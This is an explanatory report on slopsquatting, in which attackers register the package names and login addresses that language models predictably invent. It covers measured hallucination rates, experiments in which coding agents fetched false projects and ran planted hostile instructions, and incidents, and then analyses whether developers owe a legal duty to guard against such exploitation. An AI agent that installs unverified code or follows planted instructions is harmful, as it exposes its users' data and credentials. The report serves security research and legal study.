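# Who answers when attackers exploit predictable errors in AI models

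## How attackers use the mistakes that AI models repeat

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot run on language models. Models sometimes present something false as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. Many hallucinations vary from one conversation to the next, but others recur whenever somebody asks a similar question. Some of these recurring hallucinations are names of things that do not exist, such as a software package or a bank's login page. Many of these names are available for anyone to register. An attacker who learns which false name a model tends to give can register it, put something harmful there and wait for users to follow the model's answer.

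An attacker who exploits a model's predictable error commits a crime and should be held liable for the harm. But attackers are often hard to find, so victims may seek compensation from the company that trained the model, because the model directed them to the trap. The questions are then whether the company had a duty to reduce the error or guard against its consequences, and who bears the loss if nobody had that duty.

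### Why a model repeats a false name

A model learns from a vast collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that this training would produce some errors even if every sentence in the collection were true. Their proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Any model that writes can also serve as a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The mistakes that the model makes as a judge, on a half-and-half mix of valid and false statements, then set a floor under the mistakes it makes as a writer:

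error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which is usually small after the first stage of training. If both subtracted terms are close to zero, a model that misjudges a tenth of the statements will write falsehoods at least a fifth of the time. Birthdays are the authors' standard example. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, and no pattern links a name to a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

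Later training reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how the industry grades its models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes gives no answer.

This explains why models make mistakes, but not why they repeat them. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that one model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates. An attacker could do little with errors that vary like this. Errors in package names are more predictable because the names follow conventions. If most packages that connect to online services combine the service's name with the same suffix, the most likely name for another such package also follows that pattern, whether or not anyone has published it.

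Models from different companies can produce the same wrong package name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models from four companies and suggests two reasons. The companies train on much the same public text, in which tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name. Their models also apply naming conventions to packages that don't follow them. If these conjectures are right, other companies' models would still produce the false name after one company corrected its own.

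Chance also affects these errors, through a setting called temperature that governs how often a model picks a less likely word. But some false names recur even when the temperature is low. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found false web addresses that recurred at the lowest temperature tested and across two families of models. Such an address is close to being the model's standard answer.

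A systematic error is a mistake that a model repeats across similar requests. An outsider can predict it by sampling, which means putting the same kind of question to the model many times. The error is also exploitable if a third party can act on it to cause harm. Systematic errors are not always exploitable. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked one model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. That error is highly regular, but it gives an attacker no name to register.

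### From a false name to a loss

Programmers seldom write all their code themselves. They install packages of ready-made code from public package registries, such as PyPI for the programming language Python and npm for JavaScript. A single command with the package's name fetches the code. According to Churilov, anyone with an email address can publish on either registry for free, and neither reviews a newcomer's first package. Web addresses are almost as easy to get, since registration is cheap and quick.

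An AI model gives many people the same name for a software package or website that doesn't exist. An attacker notices, registers the name, and puts malicious code or a forged login page under it. Later a user asks the model an ordinary question, receives the name, and installs the package or visits the site. The code then runs on the user's machine, or the user types a password into the forged page. The attacker never has to break into the model, the registry or the victim's computer, or contact the victim.

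Until an attacker registers the false name, it does little more than cause a failed installation or a "page not found" error. Afterwards the name works, which defeats the most obvious safeguard. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) warn in *Package Hallucinations*, a plain-language version of their conference paper *We Have a Package for You!*, that checking a name against the registry's list offers no protection once the attacker's package is on it. They compare the situation to a car navigation system that sometimes directs drivers to an empty field, where someone who has learned of the fault is waiting.

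An agent is an AI system that carries out actions itself. A coding agent can choose a package, install it and run the result while its user does something else. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package registries, pointed out in *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) that agents install software without a human looking at the name. Hostile code in the package then runs with the agent's permissions, which are often broad, and agents tend to hold more passwords and access keys than a programmer's own machine. In Nesbitt's example, coding agents automatically installed a malicious release on npm, published under a real name rather than an invented one, and it sent out access keys. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in tests that several coding and personal assistants on the market will also fetch what an invented name points to.

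With agents, a second company can be involved. The developer trains and releases the model, and a tool maker builds a product on it, such as a coding agent. The tool maker may not have helped train the model. Gabison and Xian (2025) make the same distinction between "model providers" and "agent providers" in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. A single company can be both.

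### The word slopsquatting

Security researchers have used the term "slopsquatting" since April 2025 for the registration of package names that models invent. Seth Larson, the developer in residence at the Python Software Foundation, coined it after Nesbitt told him the practice needed a name, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. They had been discussing the registries' records of failed requests, which show the non-existent packages that people are trying to install and hence the names most useful to attackers. TechTarget, a technology publication, dates the first observations of the practice to 2023.

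"Slopsquatting" combines "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create "Slopsquatting" Supply Chain Threat* describes typosquatting as registering slightly misspelled versions of legitimate domains, and attackers have done the same with package names for more than a decade. A package's name does not always show which kind of squatting is involved, since about half of the names that all five of Churilov's models invented are a single edit away from the name of a real package. Typosquatters rely on the victim's typing errors, whereas slopsquatters rely on errors made by a product that a company has put on the market, which is why someone might think of suing that company.

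### Two cases

Two hypothetical cases show who might sue whom. In the installation case, a retailer's programmer asks a coding agent to add a feature to the firm's online shop. A tool maker sells the agent, which runs on a developer's model. For one step, the model supplies a package name that it often invents and that an attacker registered weeks earlier. The agent installs the package without asking, and the code inside sends the shop's customer data to the attacker. The retailer pays for an investigation and loses business. Its customers lose control of their personal data, and some later lose money to fraud. These customers have never used the model and have no contract with the developer or the tool maker.

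In the login case, a consumer has lost the bookmark for a small regional bank's login page and asks a chatbot for the address. The developer runs this chatbot itself, so there is no separate tool maker. The chatbot gives a false address, where a fraudster has put up a copy of the bank's page. The consumer enters a password and a security code, and the fraudster empties the consumer's savings account.

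Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports on tests in which the security company asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family ordinary consumer questions, with no trick wording, and received many wrong web addresses. The models did worse with regional banks and credit unions than with global brands. Netcraft's explanation is that these smaller institutions rarely appear in training text.

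The consumer saw the address and could have checked it, while the programmer probably never saw the package name, and this difference will matter for blame. Nobody suffers a bodily injury in either case.

### The law in outline

A tort is an act or omission that harms a person or property in a way for which the law provides a remedy, usually money. The most common route to that money is a claim for negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, sets out what the injured person, the plaintiff, must ordinarily prove:

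- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, typically a duty of reasonable care. Motorists owe one to pedestrians.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of it, for instance by looking at a phone while driving.
- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property.
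- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two is direct enough. Lawyers call this second requirement proximate cause. It usually confines liability to harm that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable without having been careless. The best-known form is product liability, under which a commercial seller pays if a product was defective when sold and the defect caused the injury. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts give for this rule is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss better than an individual consumer can. Whether a language model counts as a product is unsettled. Gabison and Xian note that software has features of both a product and a service, and harm from a service is usually judged under negligence. Strict liability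 and negligence are also hard to separate, since some American courts decide whether a design is defective by comparing it with the alternatives, which is close to asking whether the maker took care.

The answer also depends on the place. American tort law is mostly state law, much of it made by judges case by case, so courts in two states can reach different results on the same facts. The European Union legislates mainly through regulations and directives. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, published on EUR-Lex, the Union's online law collection, a regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that states must achieve but lets them choose the form and methods. EUR-Lex gives the example of a directive on working hours that sets mandatory rest periods and a weekly limit, which each country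 applies through its own rules. European product liability also rests on a directive, so a victim in Warsaw would sue under the Polish law that implements it.

### The argument for developer liability

The case against the developer, put as a claim for negligence, has five premises:

1. The error is predictable. By sampling its own model, the developer can learn which false names recur, as an attacker can.
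2. The developer owes a duty of care to the people whom the error harms, even though the immediate danger comes from someone else's crime. Courts recognise duties of that kind only in some circumstances.
3. The attacker's crime does not excuse the developer. In legal terms it is not a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.
4. Reasonable precautions existed, and the developer failed to take them. It might have kept a blocklist of false names that the model must not output, or reserved the likeliest names before an attacker could, a step known as defensive registration.
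5. The loss is one that the law compensates.

The developer owes compensation if all five premises hold and the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. The negligence claim fails if any premise is false. Predictability affects whether the developer had a duty, how much care was reasonable and whether there was proximate cause, so weak evidence for the first premise would weaken the next three. A strict liability claim could succeed without proof of carelessness, but the plaintiff would have to show that the model is a product and that the false name is a defect in it.

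The opposing view is that the criminal who set the trap should answer for it, along with anyone who installed unknown code or entered a password without checking. On this view, a developer that warned users its model can make mistakes is no more to blame than the publisher of a street map whose misprint a robber exploits.

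## Which model errors are predictable, and how often they are exploited

The developer of a language model can look for the model's recurring errors. Whether the developer should have foreseen an attack depends partly on how regularly those errors recur and how often attackers have exploited them.

### Which errors count

An error is exploitable if it recurs, if an attacker can use it to harm someone who asked an innocent question, and if the attacker can easily list such errors without access to the model's internals. Attackers gain more when several models share an error, such as inventing the same name, because registering that name once reaches the users of all of them. But a name that only one popular model invents can still reach many people.

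A one-off hallucination, such as a wrong date for Kalai's birthday, fails because it doesn't recur.

Insecure code is a harder case. Spracklen and colleagues cite earlier research in which the first coding models produced well-known security weaknesses 40% of the time. If a model keeps writing the same weakness, an outsider can discover it by sampling the model's output and then look for programs that contain it, so the error meets every condition. Unlike an invented package name, which does almost nothing until somebody registers it, insecure code is defective as soon as the model writes it. The attacker also has to find and break into each vulnerable program, whereas people who install an invented package download the attacker's code themselves.

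Biased outputs can also be predictable. A model might consistently score job applications from one group lower, and anyone could measure this by sampling its outputs. But this error harms applicants without any attacker, so this report does not count it as exploitable.

Jailbreaks are prompts worded so that a model ignores its own rules. Some work repeatedly and on several models. However, the attacker has to write the prompt, so a programmer who asks for help with a web shop never triggers the failure.

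### The 2024 baseline

The most widely quoted measurements of invented package names come from Spracklen and colleagues, who presented them at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models on popular questions from Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site, and on requests that a model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples in total.

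It isn't always clear from code which packages it needs, so Spracklen and colleagues collected package names in three ways. They read the install commands in each answer, asked the model which packages its code required, and asked it separately which packages the original task required. They then compared every name with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024 and counted a missing name as invented. They would have counted an invented name as real if an attacker had already registered it, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

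The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names, far more than any attacker would want to register.

The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times to see which names recurred. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore identify the names a model reliably repeats by running a prompt a few more times. But the researchers repeated each prompt word for word, and real users phrase the same request in different ways, so the 43% may overstate how often a user would receive a particular name. The test also provides little evidence about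 other models, since 81% of the distinct names came from only one model.

Models made more of these errors on subjects that had become popular within the past year. This helps both attackers and developers guess where the errors will be.

### The same prompts on newer models

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Early versions of the resulting paper reported rates of 4.62–6.10% and 127 names that all five models invented. Both figures have been widely repeated, but version 4, from November 2026, replaces them.

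Two mistakes had inflated the earlier figures. Churilov had compared the names with package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages, and counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have different names for installing it and for using it in a program. For example, programmers install Pillow but write "import PIL". Of the names that dropped off the shared list, 26 came only from correct code of this kind. For version 4, Churilov checked the remaining names against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and the rates fell by about a fifth.

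| Model | Invented share of all packages named | Answers with at least one invented name | Prompts that yielded no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per package and the best rate per answer, mainly because it produced no code for almost a third of the prompts. All five models are close to the best commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek's model, which anyone can download, no longer lags behind the others.

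Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Counting Python's built-in modules as packages would have raised that average to 32.3%, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the counting rules match.

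The corrected list of package names that all five models invent has 104 entries, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names the models invented, but Churilov's counts imply that they account for about 42% of the times a model gave an invented name (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker could therefore exploit a large share of these errors with a short list of names, and a developer could start by guarding against the same list.

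Outsiders cannot register every one of the 104 names. Four are in a part of npm that belongs to an organisation, and PyPI prohibits some names. PyPI's security team found that 41 names on the older, longer list were still open to registration, but did not say which. Churilov gives no new estimate of how many are open.

Sampling all five models cost about $1,160, including $11 for DeepSeek's and $427 for Google's. An attacker interested in a single model could therefore spend very little, and a developer sampling its own model would pay only for the computing. This low cost is the best evidence for the first premise of the argument for liability, since it would be negligible for any large company.

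The evidence has gaps. Churilov took one answer per prompt and so didn't measure how often a model repeats a name. Agreement between five models suggests that many of the errors are not random, but it doesn't replace repeating prompts ten times, as the 2024 study did. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low. Churilov also didn't test agents that can look up a package before installing it. The models date from October 2025 to March 2026, and later ones may behave differently. JavaScript had the higher average error rate in 2024, but in 2026 every model did worse in Python, so a developer who sampled one release would have to sample the next one as well.

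### How often somebody registers an invented name

An accident created a natural experiment that let Churilov test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. On 29 April 2026 Churilov sent the shared list privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that monitors package registries. The next day the list went into a public repository by mistake, where it stayed until 7 November. Other invented names never became public, so the two groups could be compared.

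Before looking up any registrations, Churilov specified the main comparison in writing. It was between published names, which all five models invent, and unpublished names that exactly four models invent, with the two groups matched for frequency and length. Churilov found registrations for 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rates runs from 6.9 percentage points lower for the published names to 2.5 points higher.

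Publication therefore probably didn't have a large effect in this case. But a study of this size could reliably detect only a jump from about 1% to 10.5% or more, and few people may have seen the list. Churilov knows of 20 downloads and one public copy. The result doesn't show that a widely advertised list would be harmless.

Somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%, within about six months. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed, and it is the only confirmed attack. Another was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation. The only published name among the 25 belonged to an empty package. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the packages, so the number of attacks among them is unknown.

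The risk seems greater when past malware is counted. At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, and the models still suggested them after the registries had removed it. But this doesn't prove that the attackers took the names from a model. They may have been ordinary typosquatters who chose names close to those of popular packages, and the models may have made similar errors later.

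Registration alone is weak evidence of an attack. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested small models that programmers can run on their own computers. About half of the 179 package names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI. The detector relied mostly on whether a package listed any maintainers and a GitHub page, so the packages it found were suspicious but not proven to be malicious. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that researchers had cited as examples of model inventions and found all four on PyPI. One belonged to an unrelated table formatter whose last release was in November 2012, long before anyone could have chosen a name because chatbots recommended it.

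Official malware records can be misleading because they can include packages from bug bounty researchers, who look for security flaws in return for rewards. An episode of OpenSourceMalware's podcast attributed 25–41% of the malicious packages added to a public database between October 2024 and January 2025 to these researchers.

### Agents that fetch what a model invents

Models get GitHub addresses wrong as well as package names. On GitHub, where programmers share projects, an address combines the owner's name with the project's name. Users tend to remember only the project's name, so a model has to supply the owner's. Spira and colleagues asked six models 100 times each for the address of ten popular projects from 2025 and five older ones. The models gave a wrong answer 92.4% of the time for the recent projects and 0.9% of the time for the old ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model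 and recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the false owner's name was free to register. The name often followed so directly from the project's name that an attacker could guess it without asking a model. Model developers can foresee these errors even more easily, because they know when their training data ends and can expect the model to guess the owner of almost any project that became popular afterwards.

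Spira and colleagues then registered a false address for one popular project and asked six coding tools to fetch it by name. They kept only a harmless copy of the project online and added the hostile instructions on their own test machine. Each tool had 20 attempts:

| Coding tool | Fetched the false project | Ran the planted code |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 | 5 |
| Cursor CLI | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 4 |
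| Windsurf | 20 | 13 |
| Copilot Chat | 7 | 7 |
| Cline | 11 | 9 |

Twenty attempts are too few to rank the tools. Windsurf's 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%, and Gemini CLI's 20% with one from 8% to 42%. The tools also ran different models, and the researchers had chosen a project whose false address was unusually common. The experiment shows that the attack works against products on the market, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it. The choice of tool matters as well as the model, since wrong addresses became rare when Cursor CLI searched the web first.

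Spira and colleagues ran a related test on personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which users extend with "skills", small bundles of instructions and code from an online marketplace. They picked 14 skills with easily confused names and asked OpenClaw to install each one ten times. In 127 of the 140 attempts, it chose a name that didn't belong to any skill in the marketplace. When they tested three assistants with hostile skills, the planted instructions succeeded in 40–100% of attempts, depending on the assistant, the model and the type of attack, with ten attempts for each combination.

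The cause of some of these errors makes it harder to decide who should answer for them. The assistants often dropped a word from the skill's name. The researchers blame the marketplace's installation guide, which repeats that word so often that the models seem to treat it as filler. A developer sampling its model without the guide might never see the mistake, in which case the marketplace or the tool maker would be better placed to predict it.

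### Incidents outside the laboratory

Researchers have also registered model-invented package names and counted the downloads. According to Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed in early 2024 that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. He uploaded an empty package under that name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. The downloads show that users do install invented packages, although some may have come from people who followed Alibaba's instructions rather than a model's.

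The package name react-codeshift, which seems to blend the names of two real JavaScript packages, spread mainly through copying. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced it to a batch of 47 model-written skill files that a programmer added to a public repository in October 2025. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 to keep it from attackers, it had spread to 237 repositories, nearly all of them direct copies of the original. The package then drew one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the copied instructions, and nobody was harmed.

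In this case, a single hallucinated name became dangerous because people and agents reused it without checking. The case doesn't show that models keep inventing the same name. The developer could have sampled its model many times without finding the name, but anyone searching public code could have found it, so sampling does not reveal every error that can lead to harm.

Some malicious packages have names that a model might invent. Durnas describes unused-imports, which sounds like short for the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports. It contained malware and was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February, some of which were probably real installations. But Durnas, whose employer sells protection against such packages, concedes that nobody can prove why the attacker picked the name. A person might shorten the real name in the same way.

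The largest supposed case is from August 2026, when attackers flooded npm with malicious packages within about two days. The packages installed software that stole data and gave the attackers remote access to victims' computers. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls the attack slopsquatting in its title, but its text says only that the names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated, a judgement that The Hacker News (2026) attributes to the researcher Paul McCarty. Some later coverage dropped this doubt. Loupia (2026) presents the link to hallucinations as fact in the title *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*.

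The names look like the work of a script that combined words from a template, which is a simpler explanation. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* notes that many of the names contain one of two recurring keywords and that many packages share similar version numbers. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) counted 789 different packages and describes a large number of disposable publisher accounts. Asking popular models ordinary questions and checking whether the names come up could settle the matter, but OpenSourceMalware reports no such test. Without one, the campaign shows that criminals can fill a registry with hundreds of malicious packages in two days, but not that they used a model's errors to choose the names.

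*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes a near miss at the software firm Softjourn, and is the report closest to the installation case. A coding agent recommended a package to an engineer there. The model had made up the name, and an attacker had registered it and added malicious code. Softjourn requires its staff to check by hand any package that an AI recommends. The engineer found that the repository was only a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install the package. The account is second-hand and comes from a company blog, but if it is accurate, every step of the attack happened except installation. The retailer's agent in the installation case would have installed the package without asking.

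The evidence on login pages comes mostly from tests. Netcraft asked for the login pages of 50 brands, and about a third of the 131 host names it received did not belong to the brand. Most of those led to unregistered or inactive sites that an attacker might take over. Unit 42 found that some false addresses recur reliably enough for a fraudster to choose them in advance. Netcraft also found that the search assistant Perplexity had answered a question about the login page of the bank Wells Fargo with a link to a live fake. Perplexity had retrieved this page rather than invented its address. A customer who typed in a password would suffer the same loss either way, but the developer could not have found this error by listing the addresses its model makes up.

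None of these accounts identifies a person or company that lost money because a model invented a name and an attacker registered it. There may be few such victims, or they may be hard to recognise. A malicious package looks the same whether its name came from a model, a typing error or an old tutorial, and a company that discovers a theft may never learn why the package was installed. The retailer would need the agent's logs to prove where the name came from, while the consumer in the login case could show the chat if it was still in the account's history.

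## Whether foreseeing a crime creates a duty to guard against it

Even if the agent's logs prove that the package name in the installation case came from the model, the retailer still has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, which is the second premise of the argument for liability. Evidence that the developer could predict the error isn't enough to show this, because people foresee many crimes that they have no duty to prevent. For example, someone who notices that a neighbour has gone on holiday and left a window open can foresee a burglary, but if one happens, the neighbour has no claim against the person who noticed.

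A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated it, but the defendant has a duty only if the law required them to take care to protect people like the plaintiff. A judge usually decides whether a duty exists for a whole class of cases, while a jury usually decides whether a particular defendant was careless. American states disagree about how much weight courts should give foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists.

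### Creating a danger and failing to prevent one

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, professors and practising lawyers, sums up the law in its Restatements. Courts often follow these but don't have to. Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care. A court can make an exception for a class of cases if it can state a principle or policy that justifies one. Under section 37, people who did not create the risk have no duty of care unless one of a few exceptions applies.

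The best-known exception is a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Because of such relationships, innkeepers and schools must take reasonable care to protect their guests and pupils from others, and parents must take reasonable care to stop their young children from hurting people. The Restatement's list of these relationships leaves room for additions, but it does not include software companies and their users. A developer has no such relationship with a fraudster it has never met.

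A plaintiff would therefore do better to argue that the developer created the danger. Suppose a developer learns that a rival's model keeps inventing a certain package name. The developer has not endangered the rival's users, so under section 37 it may ignore the problem. But if its own model gives out the name, the developer has supplied the false statement that leads programmers to the attacker's package.

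Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or permits it. This rule addresses the reply a developer could make, that an unregistered name is harmless and only the attacker made it dangerous. The separate doctrine of superseding cause determines whether the attacker's crime cuts off the developer's liability.

But the Restatement helps these plaintiffs only by analogy. Sections 7 and 37 concern physical harm, which means injury to a person's body or damage to tangible property, not the theft of customer data or savings.

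### Cars that were easy to steal

The lawsuits over stolen Kia and Hyundai cars are the closest analogy, because there too strangers used a product's known weakness to commit crimes. The cars lacked an immobilizer, a device that keeps the engine from starting without the correct key. The facts below come mainly from *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025), an order by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The court had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

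Immobilizers had become standard among the world's carmakers by the 1990s and, according to studies, account for much of the later fall in car theft. Yet between 2011 and 2022 Kia and Hyundai sold 25 models in the United States without immobilizers or anything equivalent. The companies did install immobilizers in some of their more expensive cars. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported that Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, said they also installed them in cars sold in Canada and Mexico.

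In late 2020, teenagers who called themselves the Kia Boyz began posting videos that showed how to steal these Kias and Hyundais with simple tools, often in under a minute. Thefts rose sharply in the first half of 2021, and Minneapolis reported an 836% increase in Kia and Hyundai thefts from 2021 to 2022. Thieves filmed themselves speeding through school zones, and some used the cars in drive-by shootings. The Sixth Circuit (2025), another federal appeals court, heard appeals involving two bystanders, one killed by a 15-year-old fleeing the police in a stolen Kia and the other seriously injured by a 16-year-old joyriding in a stolen Hyundai.

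The carmakers handed out wheel locks and issued a software update, which some of the cars could not receive. They did not recall the cars to install immobilizers.

Seventeen cities and towns in seven states sued for the cost of dealing with the thefts, crashes and other crimes. Their claims included negligence and public nuisance but not product liability, because they had not bought or used the cars. The retailer's customers in the installation case are in a similar position, since they never used the model.

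In November 2023 James Selna, the federal trial judge in California who handled the combined lawsuits, let almost all the cities' claims proceed. He reasoned that a carmaker can foresee that its choices about theft protection will determine how much others have to spend responding to theft, and that the burden of fitting reasonable protection was slight compared with the harm. But he recognised that judges could disagree about the law, and in January 2024 he allowed an early appeal on whether a duty to protect against other people's crimes can rest on foreseeability alone, without a special relationship.

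### Wisconsin and Ohio

The Ninth Circuit answered this question under the law of two states in a separate, non-precedential decision on 20 June 2025, *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025). It ruled for the cities under both states' laws, but for different reasons.

Wisconsin has the broadest rule. Its supreme court has held that everyone has a duty "to the world at large" to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The cities met that standard by plausibly alleging that they were foreseeable victims. The carmakers objected that they had no special relationship with the cities. The judges replied that in Wisconsin the lack of such a relationship removes only a heightened duty, and that everyone still owes ordinary care in their own activities, including designing cars.

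For Ohio law, the Ninth Circuit relied on *Cincinnati v. Beretta*, a 2002 decision of the Ohio Supreme Court. Cincinnati had sued gun manufacturers over how they designed, marketed and distributed firearms. The manufacturers argued that they had no duty to protect the city from criminals because they had no special relationship with it. The Ohio court rejected this argument because the city was complaining about the manufacturers' own conduct. Manufacturers could be liable if they were "themselves negligent" in a way that created an illegal market and led to foreseeable injury. The Ninth Circuit saw the same kind of duty in the car cases and distinguished it from a duty to protect the cities from third parties.

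The retailer's customers could use the Ohio argument against a developer. They would be asking the developer to take care over what its own model outputs, not to police package registries or catch fraudsters.

But a negligence claim can fail even when there is a duty. Eight days before the appeals court ruled, Selna had held that the Ohio Product Liability Act bars the negligence claims of five Ohio cities, according to Law360's case page *In Re: Kia Hyundai Vehicle Theft Litigation*. The act replaces the judge-made law on defective products. The Ohio Supreme Court had already held in December 2024 that it also abolishes public nuisance claims arising from the sale of a product, as the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Ohio Supreme Court Decision in Key Product Liability/Public Nuisance Lawsuit* (2024) reports.

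This statute might affect AI models differently from cars. In *Deditch v Uber Technologies Inc*, a lawsuit over a car crash, a federal judge in Cleveland considered claims about the design of mobile phone apps. He noted that the statute's text does not appear to abolish negligence claims over the design of something that isn't a "product". In July 2025 he asked the Ohio Supreme Court to settle the point, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Lyft Car-Crash Liability Question Sent to Ohio Justices* (2025). On the judge's reading, a plaintiff bringing a negligence claim over a language model in Ohio would be better off if the model were not a product.

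One of the three appeal judges, Bridget Bade, dissented because she concluded that federal law preempts, or displaces, the cities' negligence claims, a ground unrelated to duty. A federal safety standard requires cars to have some protection against theft but leaves the method to the manufacturer. The agency that wrote it in 1968 did not want to discourage new anti-theft technology. Under two US Supreme Court decisions, state law cannot require one particular device if preserving the manufacturer's choice was a significant aim of the federal rule. The cities said they would have accepted equivalent technology, but Bade found only four vague references to it in their 543-paragraph complaint.

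An AI developer could use Bade's argument only if a federal rule covered the same error and deliberately left the choice of safeguard open. A plaintiff could reduce the risk by asking for reasonable protection against invented names rather than a specific measure such as a blocklist.

### The question New York did not answer

The appeals court found no New York decision that recognised or rejected a duty of this kind, so it referred the question to the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, instead of predicting how New York would rule. The question was whether the carmakers owed the five New York municipalities in the case a duty of reasonable care in designing, making and distributing their cars.

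New York's judges treat duty as a question of policy, considering what people reasonably expect of one another, how many claims would follow and whether the defendant would in effect become an insurer. The carmakers relied on *Hamilton v. Beretta*, in which the same court had applied this approach to gunmakers in 2001. Relatives of people killed with handguns had argued that the manufacturers should have supervised their distributors to keep guns away from criminals.

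The court found no duty, mainly because there could be thousands of plaintiffs and the connection between a manufacturer and a shooting was remote. A gun passed from the manufacturer to a distributor, a retailer and often a lawful buyer or a thief before anyone fired it at a victim. The court wanted stronger evidence that the manufacturers were "a direct link in the causal chain" and could realistically have prevented the killings.

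*Hamilton* and *Cincinnati v. Beretta* reached opposite results on similar claims about a year apart. The Ohio court asked whether the gun manufacturers themselves had been careless. The New York court also considered how closely the manufacturers' conduct was connected to each death, and how many people could sue if it recognised a duty.

The Ninth Circuit saw three differences between *Hamilton* and the car cases. The relatives in *Hamilton* complained about marketing and distribution, while the cities complained mainly about design. The cities also alleged that the cars were flawed, but the guns had no defect, and New York's judges had said the problem was that "they work too well". Finally, the cities had not yet had to prove anything, whereas *Hamilton* came after a trial at which the relatives had failed to connect the deaths to negligently marketed guns or show that different marketing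 would have prevented them.

A model that invents a package name is like the car in this respect. Nobody who asks for working code wants a package that doesn't exist, so the name is an error whether or not a criminal uses it. A model that writes a persuasive letter for a fraudster is more like the gun, since it does what its maker intended. Developers can therefore rely less on *Hamilton* in the two running cases than in a case about ordinary misuse.

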